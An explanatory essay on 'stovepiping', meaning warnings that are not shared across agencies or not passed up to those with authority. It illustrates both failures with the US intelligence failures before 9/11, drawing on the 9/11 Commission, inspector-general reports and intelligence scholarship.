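# Horizontal and vertical stovepiping: warnings not shared and warnings not passed up

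## What stovepiping means and how a warning travels

Stovepiping is a term, mostly from government and intelligence work, for information that moves up one chain of command without crossing to others. People use it to explain why an organisation that held the signs of a coming disaster failed to prevent it. The standard example is the United States government before 11 September 2001, when members of al Qaeda, the Islamist organisation led by Usama Bin Ladin, hijacked four airliners. Much of the argument about that case concerns two different breakdowns. The people who held the parts of a warning may never have told one another, or the warning may never have reached anyone with the power to act on it. Both can happen in any organisation that relies on its staff to report danger, including the companies that train the most capable AI models.

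### The pipe and its two meanings

A stovepipe carries smoke straight up and lets none out at the sides, and a bureaucratic stovepipe does the same with reports. Reports pass from a field officer to a station chief, then to a division and a director, but none reach the officer in another agency who has the rest of the information. The term "stovepiping" therefore first meant a failure to share information horizontally. By the mid-1990s, congressional staff were using it to describe intelligence collection, where the people who ran intercepts, satellite imagery and human spies managed their work largely separately.

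The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the United States government, used the word in the same way. *How to Do It?*, the chapter of its 2004 report on reorganising the government, begins its explanation of stovepipes with legal authority. The director of the CIA commands the agency's people overseas, the secretary of defense will not let others give orders to the armed forces, and the Justice Department keeps the decision to seek arrest warrants. Each department therefore needs its own intelligence service. The commission wrote that it is hard to break down stovepipes when so many stoves are "legally and politically entitled to have cast-iron pipes of their own."

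Secrecy rules made stovepiping worse. An official had to show a "need to know" before another agency would share information, which assumes that somebody can tell in advance who will need it. Officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The commissioners wanted agencies to share "horizontally" instead, through databases that staff could search across agency lines. They still saw some sense in the old caution, because restricting access limits what one traitor can give away. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves*, an earlier chapter, recalls the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold the Soviet Union the names of American operatives and agents, a number of whom died.

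The investigative reporter Seymour Hersh used the word in nearly the opposite sense in "The Stovepipe", a *New Yorker* article of 27 October 2003 about the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before that year's invasion (cited in Wald 2006, *Analysts & Policymakers*). According to the Sun Journal, a newspaper, he meant shooting unconfirmed reports up to decision-makers without analysis. WBUR (2003), a Boston radio station that had him on air that month, gave the word a broader sense that included overrides and manipulation. Stovepiping of this kind cannot fully explain the error about Iraq, because the agencies had believed since the end of the 1990s, before George W. Bush took office, that Saddam Hussein was pursuing such weapons, according to Brookings (2016).

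In the stovepiping Hersh described, raw reports reach the top without an analyst checking them. Here, "vertical stovepiping" means only that a sound warning is blocked at some desk on its way up, and Hersh's kind is called "unvetted piping". The distinction matters in practice because fixing a blockage can lead to unvetted piping. The 9/11 Commission found that after the attacks, officials circulated practically every reported threat, however dubious, and some of these reports went as far as the President.

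### From the first sign to the order

A warning begins when someone notices something, such as an intercepted call or an odd student at a flight school. Someone then has to compare that fragment with others and see a pattern. The finding goes up through supervisors and committees to a leader, who decides what to do, and orders go down to the people who will search the bags or make the arrest.

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Nikki Ikani, an intelligence scholar at Leiden University, calls a warning's path upward a "warning journey" through many units, each of which may be able to stop the warning. The journey also takes time, so a warning can arrive too late even if every unit passes it on. Defences take a while to mobilise, and after a certain point in any emergency, further warning helps less and less. Ikani gives the example of Pearl Harbor. The last messages about a Japanese attack arrived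 on the morning of 7 December 1941, when effective action may no longer have been possible.

In the United States of 2001 the work fell to several bodies, whose powers the 9/11 Commission sets out at length:

- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathered and analysed intelligence with the president as its chief customer, and had no police powers or internal security role at home.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) pursued terrorism inside the country, mainly by building criminal cases, through 56 field offices that largely set their own priorities.
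- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepted foreign communications and avoided anything domestic.
- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the security rules that airlines and airports had to follow, and kept a 40-person intelligence unit to assess threats to aviation.
- The National Security Council staff worked in the White House for the president's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice in 2001, and coordinated policy among the departments.
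- The Counterterrorism Security Group brought together mid-level officials from the various agencies under Richard Clarke, a member of that White House staff, who could coordinate the agencies but not command them.

George Tenet ran the CIA and, as Director of Central Intelligence, was the nominal head of all the intelligence agencies. He could not give orders to the heads of the other agencies or move money between agencies, though many people assumed the title gave him those powers.

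Reports came in by the thousand, so each day CIA staff chose what to include in the President's Daily Brief, six to eight short articles for a handful of senior officials. The Senior Executive Intelligence Brief covered mostly the same subjects for a wider readership, usually with less information, to protect sources and methods. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, the Attorney General, the director of the FBI and Clarke all received this wider brief but not the President's. Clarke saw a great deal of other terrorism reporting, but not what the CIA, the FBI and the NSA kept internal. People still argue about whether the President's brief of 6 August 2001, on Bin Ladin's intention to strike inside the United States, amounted to a warning.

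### Sorting the failures

The kind of failure is best judged by the role of the party who went without the information. If that party had other relevant information, or was itself at risk, the failure is horizontal. If it had the authority to order, stop or change something, the failure is vertical. If a party with authority received the warning but did not respond in proportion to it, the channels worked and the case is a failure to act. An organisation chart is a poor guide to these distinctions, because a message can pass from one agency to another and still be on its way up to someone with authority.

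The FAA experienced both horizontal and vertical stovepiping. In 1998 the FBI looked into whether terrorists might use flight training, and in 2001 an FBI communication from Phoenix warned of radicals attending flight schools. The 9/11 Commission found that neither reached FAA headquarters. This was a horizontal failure, because the FAA's analysts held other information about threats to aircraft and oversaw the industry in danger. There was also a vertical failure within the agency. Its intelligence unit had a good deal of material on the threat of hijacking, but Jane Garvey, the head of the FAA, who could have changed the rules for every airline in the country, was unaware of it.

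Warnings do not always fit neatly into one category. The FAA as a whole had authority over the airlines, so the Phoenix message was also, in a sense, a warning that never reached someone who could act. Garvey's staff screened what she saw, but neither she nor her deputy routinely reviewed the daily intelligence, so the problem was partly what reached her and partly how seldom she looked. In such cases it helps to ask whether the recipient would have had to recognise a pattern or give an order for the message to matter.

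Ikani's typology is useful here because it separates three dimensions in which a warning can fail, each with five grades. The analytical dimension covers how well and how early analysts understood the threat. The process dimension covers communication, and the political dimension covers receptivity, the readiness of decision-makers to believe a warning and act on it.

| Grade | Analysis | Communication | Receptivity |
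|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Analysts judge the threat accurately | The warning reaches decision-makers in an effective form | Leaders accept it, consider action and have time to avert, soften or deter the threat |
| Near success | Nearly complete, with minor inaccuracies | Minor delays, with time left to act | Leaders understand it well but may doubt the right course |
| Moderate success or failure | Incomplete, or wrong in part | Delay or confusion narrows the options | Bias limits the options, but leaders take some action |
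| Significant failure | Incomplete, inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Leaders do little, because of bias, competing interests or unclear responsibility |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | Nothing reaches leaders in time for them to act | Leaders do not understand it, have no options or cannot agree |

The same episode can be graded differently in each column. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli leaders received warning but hesitated to mobilise, because doing so would hurt the economy and might push Egypt and Syria towards war. In early 2022, American agencies warned in detail that Russia could invade Ukraine. The Biden administration believed them, which Ikani counts as a success even though the invasion went ahead. The French and German governments received the warning too but were not persuaded, in good part because the Iraq intelligence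 two decades earlier had left them distrustful.

These columns fit the horizontal–vertical distinction only loosely. A horizontal failure spoils the analysis, because nobody can judge a pattern when its pieces are held elsewhere, but Ikani also puts warnings "scattered across institutions" under communication, together with warnings that stall on the way up. Anyone deciding whether to fix the sideways links or the upward ones has to split that column in two. The treatment of leaders differs too. By Ikani's political standard, a leader who takes a warning seriously and dismisses it on its substance has done nothing wrong. Calling the same decision a failure to act requires a view of what response would have been proportionate, and such views are easy to form once the attack has happened.

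Ikani drew the typology from the existing literature and illustrated it with three well-documented cases, including Britain's warnings about COVID-19, so it is not evidence about which failures are common.

### General and specific warnings

A general warning is notice that a serious attack or other harm is likely, without a time, place or method. A specific warning is notice of particular people, places, methods or dates that someone can act on. Intelligence writers often call these strategic and tactical warnings. At the end of June 2001, American officials had a strong general warning, an advisory of a high probability of near-term "spectacular" attacks with numerous casualties. A suspect's name and flight number would have been a specific warning.

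A general warning can justify more guards, a higher state of alert or a larger budget, but an arrest requires a specific one. In practice, many organisations wait for a specific warning before they act. The FAA's leaders had no "specific and credible" evidence of a plot against civil aviation, so they focused on safety and crowded airports. The 9/11 Commission observed that the agency had historically taken decisive security measures only after a disaster or the discovery of a particular plot. A general warning can therefore pass through every level intact and still reach someone who sees no way to act on it.

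Passing a specific warning upward may make it more general. Each level condenses what it received, and names and places are easy to cut. An account of the warning that reached a leader therefore has to include how much detail was left.

### An illustration with numbers

In a hypothetical agency, three units each hold one fragment of a plot, and each shares its fragment with probability 0.5. The full warning can be assembled only if all three share, which happens 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). An assembled warning must then pass through four levels of management, each of which forwards it with probability 0.7, so it reaches the leader 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The overall chance that the leader receives the full warning is therefore about 3% (0.125 × 0.24).

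If a reform makes sharing perfect but doesn't change how managers behave, the leader receives the warning 24% of the time. If it makes forwarding perfect but doesn't change how units share, the figure is 12.5%. Both are large improvements on 3%, but the warning is still lost at least three-quarters of the time. With these numbers, fixing sharing helps more, but two more levels of management would reverse that. The chance of a warning getting through the managers would fall to just under 12%, making forwarding the worse obstacle.

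The 3% figure assumes that the units and managers decide independently of one another, which is unrealistic. One secrecy rule can stop all three units from sharing, and an alarming fragment is likely to move faster at every stage. If the three units always acted alike, and so did the four managers, the same individual probabilities would deliver the warning 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7). The number of people who must pass a warning on is therefore a poor guide to whether it will arrive, unless one also knows why they hold things back.

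The arithmetic also leaves out false alarms. Any desk that can stop a true warning can also stop a mistaken one, so if every warning were shared and passed up, the leader would receive all the mistaken ones too. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued about Pearl Harbor that noise hides the signals. False alarms add to that noise, and they can also reduce the receptivity that the political scientist Erik Dahl emphasizes, because a leader who has heard a summer of alarms that came to nothing has some reason to doubt the next one.

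## The view that agencies failed to tell one another

Congress was the first to make the case at length for a horizontal failure before the attacks of September 2001, through a joint investigation by the House and Senate intelligence committees. The Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002) conceded that nothing the agencies had collected gave the time, place and specific nature of the plot. It still judged much of the information clearly relevant when taken together, and found that the agencies too often failed to consider it that way. It blamed this partly on poor sharing, which it traced to differences in the agencies' missions, legal powers and cultures. Information had also failed to circulate within individual agencies and to reach state and local authorities.

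In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the CIA and the FBI failed to adapt after the Cold War, more because of their structures, cultures and incentives than because of mistakes by individuals. If she is right, different people should have repeatedly made similar omissions. That is roughly what happened in the cases of Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two of the hijackers.

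Their case is the best evidence for a horizontal failure because officials could have acted on it without understanding the plot or imagining an airliner as a weapon. Two suspected terrorists were on their way to the United States, and the ordinary procedure was to put their names on a watchlist and tell the FBI.

### Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok and Los Angeles

In late 1999 NSA analysts studied communications associated with three men whom they knew only as Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Intelligence officials suspected, correctly, that the first two might belong to "an operational cadre." The NSA's database held enough earlier material to suggest that Nawaf's surname was al Hazmi. Nobody searched it, because the agency thought its job was to support customers such as the CIA, and it waited for one of them to ask. With the full name, the State Department could have found that Hazmi had an American visa,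 issued in Jeddah on almost the same day as Khalid al Mihdhar's. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes these events.

In early January 2000 the two men went to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, for a meeting of suspected terrorists. The CIA followed the meeting through surveillance and learned that Mihdhar had a visa for the United States. When he and his companions flew on to Bangkok, word reached the authorities too late and the men disappeared into the city. On 14 January the head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking them, but the commission found no evidence that anyone was. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on 15 January.

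The CIA nearly told the FBI about the visa. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), on 5 January an FBI officer on loan to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center drafted a message to the Bureau about the men's travel. The message was never sent, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. On the same day, a colleague sent a cable to several CIA offices reporting that the FBI had received the information. The colleague could not later recall how the FBI had received it, and the inspector general's team could neither confirm nor rule out that it had. Nobody at the center checked with the FBI, and anyone who read the cable had reason to think the FBI had already been told.

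In March 2000 the CIA station in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. Several people in the agency's Bin Ladin unit opened the cable, but none acted on it. The desk officer who had handled the Kuala Lumpur case had moved to other work.

Meanwhile, Mihdhar and Hazmi were living in California and had numerous contacts with a long-standing FBI counterterrorism informant. The December 2002 version of the Joint Inquiry's report redacts this finding, but the inquiry's *Abridged Findings and Conclusions* includes it. The FBI's San Diego office, which handled the informant, received none of the intelligence about the two men before the attacks, so it never asked him to find out more about them. The informant denied any advance knowledge of the plot. Even so, this is an especially clear horizontal failure, because the CIA had the men's names while the FBI had a source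 who knew them.

### The identification of Khallad

In October 2000 al Qaeda bombed the American warship USS *Cole* in Yemen. FBI investigators there learned that a man called Khallad had helped direct the attack. The FBI and the CIA shared an informant who knew him, and in early January 2001 the informant looked at two photographs from the Kuala Lumpur meeting. He did not recognise Mihdhar in the first, but he was 90% certain that the second showed Khallad.

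This meant that Mihdhar had been with someone who had helped bomb an American warship. The CIA did not resume its search for him or tell the FBI about the identification. George Tenet, the CIA's director, and Cofer Black, who ran the Counterterrorist Center, later testified that the FBI had access to the identification from the beginning. The 9/11 Commission, drawing on documents that the drafters of that testimony had not seen, concluded that the FBI's main *Cole* investigators learned of it only after 11 September.

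The reason seems to have been fairly mundane. The informant spoke almost no English, the FBI agent on the scene did not understand his languages, and security concerns kept the meetings short, so the CIA officer usually did not translate. The FBI agent later received the reports that the CIA circulated to other agencies, but the identification appeared only in more detailed internal reports that he could not see. The CIA officer does not remember the identification and may not have understood why it mattered. The two men were friends, and the commission used the episode to show that agencies can fail to share information even when their officers get along.

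### The New York meeting of 11 June 2001

As threat reports mounted in May 2001, a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the commission calls "John", went back to the old cables about Kuala Lumpur, which mentioned Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. He concluded that "something bad was definitely up", but he was thinking about Southeast Asia and did not raise with his FBI counterpart the possibility that the men were in the United States. He later compared the CIA's approach to a zone defence, in which each player guards an area, and the FBI's to man-to-man marking.

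John gave three of the surveillance photographs to "Jane", an FBI analyst on the *Cole* case. She learned that one of the men was Mihdhar, but John did not tell her why the meeting had been under surveillance or that an informant had identified Khallad. On 11 June she took the photographs to New York with "Dave", a CIA analyst, to show the FBI agents investigating the bombing. The agents wanted to know why the men had been followed and where the rest of the photographs were.

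Dave knew about Mihdhar's visa, his stated plan to visit New York, Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and the link to Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he volunteered nothing. He later told investigators that, as a CIA analyst, he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he had known the answers.

Jane, too, withheld information. She had found NSA reports in an intelligence database connecting Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The reports carried a notice forbidding anyone to share them with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office, so she decided she could not tell the agents. The agents already knew of the facility from their work on the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, and the commission believed the link would have made them very interested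 in Mihdhar. He received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

Putting people from both agencies in one room was therefore not enough. Dave thought the information belonged to the CIA, and Jane thought a rule forbade her to share hers. A clearer rule might have let Jane speak, but Dave would have needed a reason to think that telling the FBI was part of his job.

### The August search and the wall

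John also asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA's Bin Ladin unit, to read through the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. She started on 24 July and found the record of Mihdhar's visa that day. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and immediately understood what it meant. The next day, the immigration service told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. By 24 August both men were on the State Department's watchlist, about nineteen months after they first landed in Los Angeles.

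Jane took on the search inside the United States. She emailed an agent in New York to say she wanted him to start as soon as possible, but when she sent the formal request on 28 August, she marked it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

An agent on the *Cole* case saw the request and wanted to join the search, but he ran into "the wall", a set of restrictions that kept information gathered for intelligence purposes from criminal investigators and prosecutors. The restrictions applied even within the FBI, because it designated some agents as "criminal" and others as "intelligence".

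Jane told the agent that he could not take part because he worked on criminal investigations, and that he should destroy his copy of the request because it contained NSA information. He asked her to check with the FBI's national security lawyers. She replied that the lawyers had said only intelligence agents could run the case or even sit in on an interview with Mihdhar. He wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die".

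The 9/11 Commission found that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The FBI wanted Mihdhar because of his possible connection to the *Cole* bombing, so the agent could have looked for him under the existing criminal case. The NSA had also approved passing its information to the agent. The wall did exist, but it did not apply here as Jane thought, and the mistake excluded the agents who knew most about al Qaeda and about finding suspects.

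The FBI gave the search to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked New York databases for a criminal record or driving licence, and checked the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On 11 September he sent a request to Los Angeles.

### Unknown, or known and not passed on

Some facts were not known to any agency before the September 11 attacks. In 2000, for example, intelligence agencies picked up contacts between someone called "Khaled" and a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The Joint Inquiry reported that only after the attacks did they work out that the caller was Mihdhar and that he had been living in the United States. Agencies could not have shared his identity or location before anyone had established them, although fuller reporting of the contacts might have helped someone to do so.

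Between January and March 2000, some 50 to 60 people read one or more of six CIA cables about the men's travel, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General. They included analysts, operations officers, managers and junior staff, at headquarters and overseas, and some were on loan from the FBI and the NSA. In December 1999, the CIA had reminded all its field offices of their duty to watchlist suspected terrorists. Some of the readers returned to the cables over the following eighteen months and had further chances to see what they meant.

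The figure counts anyone who read at least one of the six cables. It does not mean that 50 people knew about both the visa and the flight, or that any of them saw the significance of what they had read. It is still better evidence than a tally of missed opportunities, such as the ten that the 9/11 Commission listed, because choosing the opportunities requires hindsight about which moments mattered. Carelessness might be enough to explain why one officer read the cables and forgot them, but it is not enough to explain the same failure among dozens of readers in several offices. The inspector general called the episode a "systemic breakdown" and attributed it to excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and mismanagement.

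Seventeen of the officers cited in his report disputed this in the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report* (2005). They wrote that CIA instructions assigned watchlisting to field stations, not headquarters, and that the CIA put forward more names than any other agency. They also pointed out that FBI officers had the information about both men as soon as the Counterterrorist Center did. The officers were defending their own work, but they accepted that dozens of people had opened or read the cable.

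Their point about the FBI has some merit. If an FBI officer knew, it is odd to say that nobody told the FBI. But the officers in question were on loan to the CIA, and the information never reached the *Cole* investigators or the San Diego office, who had other relevant information. The objection divides the blame more fairly between the two agencies, but there was still a horizontal failure. It also casts doubt on the popular remedy of posting officers to one another's agencies and expecting information to follow. The inspector general found that the center's managers had never made clear what such officers were supposed to do.

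### Specialists without an attending physician

The commission thought that "information sharing" described the problem too narrowly. It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team. In its view, the Mihdhar case lacked someone who could draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks and notice when one had lapsed.

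The managers' testimony supports this reading. James Pavitt, who headed the CIA's clandestine service, told the 9/11 Commission that everyone involved was responsible, above all the field. Black remembered the operation as one of many. The head of the al Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct what happened, and he did not pay attention when the men dispersed. He added that his overworked staff may have slackened after the strain of the millennium alert, the weeks around New Year 2000 when the government feared several attacks at once.

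That alert is evidence against the view that sharing alone would have been enough. The commission describes the period from December 1999 to early January 2000 as the one time when information about terrorism flowed widely, even from the FBI. The Kuala Lumpur meeting took place in those same weeks, and the message about Mihdhar's visa stalled then despite the general willingness to share, because nobody was specifically responsible for passing it on.

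The same thing happened within the CIA, where no legal barrier prevented sharing. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, was already under indictment for an earlier plot, so the CIA assigned him to a branch that tracked down fugitives and did no analysis. In the spring of 2001, officers began studying reports about a "Mukhtar" who seemed to be planning terrorist activity with a senior al Qaeda figure. In June, a source reported that Mohammed was recruiting people to go to the United States. On 28 August, a cable told the Bin Ladin unit that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar. Nobody connected these three pieces of information, although the CIA had all of them.

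### Whether the reforms followed from the diagnosis

The commission proposed a National Counterterrorism Center to combine intelligence from all the agencies and plan joint operations. It also proposed a National Intelligence Director to oversee the agencies, with more power over budgets and appointments than Tenet had. In "The Perils of Shallow Theory" (2005), the political scientists Joshua Rovner and Austin Long object that the proposed reforms did not follow from the commission's diagnosis.

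Much in the Mihdhar case supports them. The people who failed to share were mostly analysts and desk officers, some of whom sat in the same building or at the same table, and it is hard to see how a new director several levels above them would have made Dave speak. The government also already had an interagency center, the Counterterrorist Center, whose stated mission included coordinating the work of all the intelligence agencies against terrorism. Officers from the FBI and the NSA worked there, yet the FBI officer's message about Mihdhar stalled inside it.

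The 9/11 Commission's best reply is an example in its proposal, in which the NSA discovers a suspected terrorist travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The new center would work out who he was and where he might go next. It would then assign tasks to the CIA abroad, border officials and the FBI, and track whether they carried them out. The example is the Mihdhar case with the manager it lacked, so this part of the plan does follow from the diagnosis. The old center belonged to the CIA, and the inspector general found that it concentrated on day-to-day operations. The head of the new center would be outside the CIA and would have a say in who ran the other agencies' counterterrorism units.

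To prevent a repeat of what happened at the New York meeting, the commission also wanted agencies to write each report first in a form that most officials could read, keep the sources and methods separate, and reward people for sharing. Jane could then have told the agents about the facility without revealing how the NSA had learned of it, and Dave would have had less reason to think it was safer to say nothing.

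The link to the National Intelligence Director is weaker. The commission's argument for that post drew mainly on budgets, appointments and the fact that Tenet had three jobs at once, though one episode also supported it. In December 1998 Tenet declared in a memorandum that "We are at war" with al Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The director of the NSA thought the memorandum applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else. A director with real authority might have cleared that up. But this was a failure to direct the agencies' efforts, which is different from failing to share a warning or pass one up, and here Rovner and Long's objection seems right.

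Even the counterterrorism center would have had limited powers. The commission wanted it to plan operations and assign responsibilities but leave execution to the agencies, with unresolved disputes going to the National Security Council and the president. The FBI would still have chosen who looked for Mihdhar, although a planner following the case might have asked why the request gave New York 30 days.

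## The view that specific warnings never rose high enough

Two other leads from the summer of 2001 began with FBI agents in the field, and the officials who could have acted on them worked at FBI headquarters, so neither lead depended on the CIA and the FBI sharing information. If the best leads stopped at headquarters, the main failure was vertical, and better links between agencies would not have fixed it. The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that before the attacks the FBI "did not have an adequate ability to know what it knew", as Salon (2004) reported.

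Coleen Rowley, the chief lawyer in the FBI's Minneapolis office, made the accusation most forcefully. In May 2002 she wrote to Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, that headquarters had deliberately put up "roadblocks" when her office tried to search a suspect's belongings. Her letter led the Justice Department's inspector general to investigate both leads. The findings support some of her charges and complicate others.

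### The Phoenix memo

On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix with almost ten years' experience of international terrorism cases, wrote to headquarters about aviation students. He had noticed an "inordinate number" of people of interest to the FBI attending aviation schools in Arizona, and he suspected that Bin Ladin might be coordinating an effort to send them. He recommended that headquarters:

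- compile a list of civil aviation schools
- establish contact with those schools
- discuss his theory with the other intelligence agencies
- seek authority to obtain visa information on people applying to the schools.

Williams addressed the memo to six people at headquarters, including the heads of the Bin Ladin unit and the Radical Fundamentalist Unit, and to two agents in New York. The 9/11 Commission found that no manager at headquarters saw it before the attacks.

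The reason was partly clerical, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004). The FBI's computer system alerted only the person to whom a clerk had assigned a task, so anyone else named on a memo had to search for it. A clerk assigned this memo to an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit, who thought it belonged with the Bin Ladin unit. She and an analyst in that unit agreed that the latter would take it over, and on 7 August the first analyst closed the task with a note that they would "reconvene on this issue."

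The second analyst wanted to do some research before sending the memo further. She wrote a to-do list on a sticky note and emailed the memo to a colleague in another field office, who did not reply. She also described it briefly to her acting unit chief, who agreed with her plan but never saw a copy. She then turned to other work and did not return to the memo before 11 September. In New York, one of the two agents read the memo, thought the theory was wrong and did not reply.

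Nobody broke a rule, because analysts were free to decide which messages mattered and when to deal with them. Their supervisors often did not know about these decisions.

The memo failed both horizontally and vertically. Williams wanted comments from people who knew more about al Qaeda than he did, but he also wanted contact with schools and access to visa records, which needed a manager's backing. Horizontal and vertical sharing were hard to separate in the FBI, because a message to every field office needed the approval of several managers, including the director. Sending one usually took weeks.

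### Moussaoui and the warrant

On 15 August 2001 a flight school near Minneapolis called the FBI about Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen training on a Boeing 747 simulator. He had no pilot's licence, had paid about $8,300 in cash and wanted to learn only how to take off and land. Agents arrested him the next day for staying in the country longer than permitted. He was carrying a knife, and a bank statement showed that he had deposited $32,000 in cash.

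Harry Samit, the agent on the case, was a former naval intelligence officer who could fly a plane. In a 26-page report, he concluded that Moussaoui was conspiring to commit a terrorist act, probably with a 747. Moussaoui refused to let the agents search his laptop, so they needed a warrant.

A criminal warrant required probable cause to believe there had been a crime. The alternative, a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), required probable cause to believe Moussaoui was the agent of a "foreign power", a term that could include a terrorist group. Headquarters doubted the evidence was good enough for either. It also warned that if the office sought a criminal warrant and failed, the FISA court would suspect the office of using intelligence powers to build a criminal case. Rowley gave similar advice at the time. She thought there was probable cause for a criminal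 warrant, but she recommended the FISA route because she expected the local prosecutors to set a higher standard.

French officials then reported that Moussaoui had recruited a man to fight in Chechnya under a rebel leader, Ibn al Khattab. A CIA employee added that Khattab had been close to Bin Ladin when the two fought together. The FBI's Minneapolis field office thought this was enough to connect Moussaoui to al Qaeda. The supervisor handling the case at headquarters, whom the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General calls "Martin", disagreed. He believed the FBI had never presented the Chechen rebels to the court as a foreign power, and that the latest intelligence did not connect Khattab with Bin Ladin.

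On 27 August Martin complained by telephone that Minneapolis had worded its request to get people "spun up." "Gary", the acting supervisor in Minneapolis, said that was good, because he was trying to stop Moussaoui from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. Martin answered that they had no evidence Moussaoui was a terrorist.

The commission reported this exchange, the most famous in the case, without qualification. The inspector general's account is less certain. It relies on Gary's notes and recollection. Martin did not remember the "spun up" remark and said he first heard the World Trade Center remark in October 2001.

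An emergency FISA request needed the approval of Michael Rolince, who ran the FBI's international terrorism operations, but Martin had not shown him the request. A colleague had already given Gary the names of Rolince and other senior officials so that "Roy", the acting head of the Minneapolis office, could go over Martin's head if necessary. Roy and Gary called Martin's unit chief instead, and Roy declined to call Rolince. The unit chief told Rolince that Minneapolis might call. Rolince said the exchange took about 20 seconds and that he received 10 to 15 such notices a week. The next day, after the FBI's chief national security lawyer advised against the warrant, Roy thanked Martin for his "help and continued support."

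On 4 September the FBI sent a teletype about Moussaoui to the CIA, the FAA and four other agencies. It summarised the known facts but left out Samit's assessment that Moussaoui planned to hijack an airplane. It also included a comment from the FAA that Middle Easterners often trained at American flight schools. Headquarters had forbidden Minneapolis to give the FAA Samit's fuller report, so his supervisor sent him to the local FAA office to supply the missing details in person. The FAA seems to have done nothing in response.

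The commission found no evidence that anyone briefed Thomas Pickard, the acting director of the FBI, or Dale Watson, his head of counterterrorism, on Moussaoui before the attacks.

### "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly"

At the CIA, staff briefed Tenet on the case on 23 August under the title "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly." They told him that Moussaoui had paid in cash, wanted to fly a 747 and hoped to simulate a flight from London to New York. They also said that the FBI had arrested him and that the CIA was working with the FBI on the case. Tenet told the commission that he saw no connection to al Qaeda at the time. He regarded the matter as an FBI case and did not discuss it with anyone at the White House or the FBI.

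The report therefore reached the head of the CIA but stalled several levels below the head of the FBI, the agency responsible for the case. Pickard had authority over the investigation but never heard of it, which was a vertical failure. Tenet could not give the FBI orders, but he could have telephoned Pickard. He did not, and this horizontal failure between the two directors left Pickard uninformed.

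Tenet's briefing suggests that neither kind of stovepiping explains the whole case. He knew the summer's threat reporting better than almost anyone, and he now had the main facts about Moussaoui, but he did not connect them. The FBI had not given him Samit's evidence in a form that pointed to al Qaeda, and he had a reason not to pursue the matter because the FBI was in charge of it.

The CIA had learned of the case through informal contacts, and by late August it was still waiting for a formal request from the FBI. On 28 August Martin asked Minneapolis to send future information for the CIA through him, because he thought things worked better when the two headquarters dealt with each other. This was a reasonable way to avoid confusion, but it made the agents' horizontal link to the CIA depend on the supervisor who had doubted their case.

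### How a warning weakens on the way up

At each level, someone passed on a summary instead of the evidence. Martin consulted four FBI lawyers about Moussaoui, and all four told him he did not have enough for a FISA warrant. He briefed each of them orally and gave none of them Samit's 26-page report, so their opinions were not four independent checks. One lawyer remembered that Martin's attitude was that Minneapolis should not get the warrant. Still, the summaries may not have changed the result. Another of the lawyers later read the full report and said it would not have altered her advice.

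The failure to pass on the Phoenix memo probably mattered more. On 22 August an analyst working with Martin printed it while searching for Khattab's name. She did not remember reading it and did not pass it on. One of the lawyers recalled asking whether the FBI knew of anyone sending people to the United States for flight training, and being told no. Martin and the analyst did not recall the question. Two of the lawyers said the memo would have led them to raise the case with the Justice Department, but the most senior of the four said it would have made no difference. The unit chief overseeing the Moussaoui case was one of the people Williams had addressed the memo to.

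The wording became milder too. Martin replaced a statement that Moussaoui was "preparing himself to fight" with one that he and a friend trained in "defensive tactics." A French source's description of Moussaoui as "the dangerous one" became "dangerous." Martin also removed the paragraph linking Khattab to Bin Ladin, and said he would add that information later if a lawyer accepted the argument. The analyst explained that they wanted the request to be less "inflammatory" and more likely to get to court. Headquarters never submitted it, so the edits cannot have caused a judge to refuse the warrant. But the teletype of 4 September, which did not have to meet a legal test, also omitted the agent's assessment.

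Priority labels hindered both leads, because a sender could lower a warning's priority alone but needed the recipient's agreement to raise it. Williams marked his memo "routine" because he had no information about a specific attack, and he expected an answer to take at least a couple of months. The later request to find Mihdhar was also marked "routine". For the Moussaoui warrant, Samit (2001) chose "immediate", the most urgent of the FBI's three labels, but Martin decided the case was not an emergency because nothing showed an attack was imminent.

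Others besides Tenet deferred to the owner of a case. The first analyst to read the Phoenix memo thought the Bin Ladin unit should decide what to do with it. The New York agent who doubted Williams's theory left the recommendations to headquarters.

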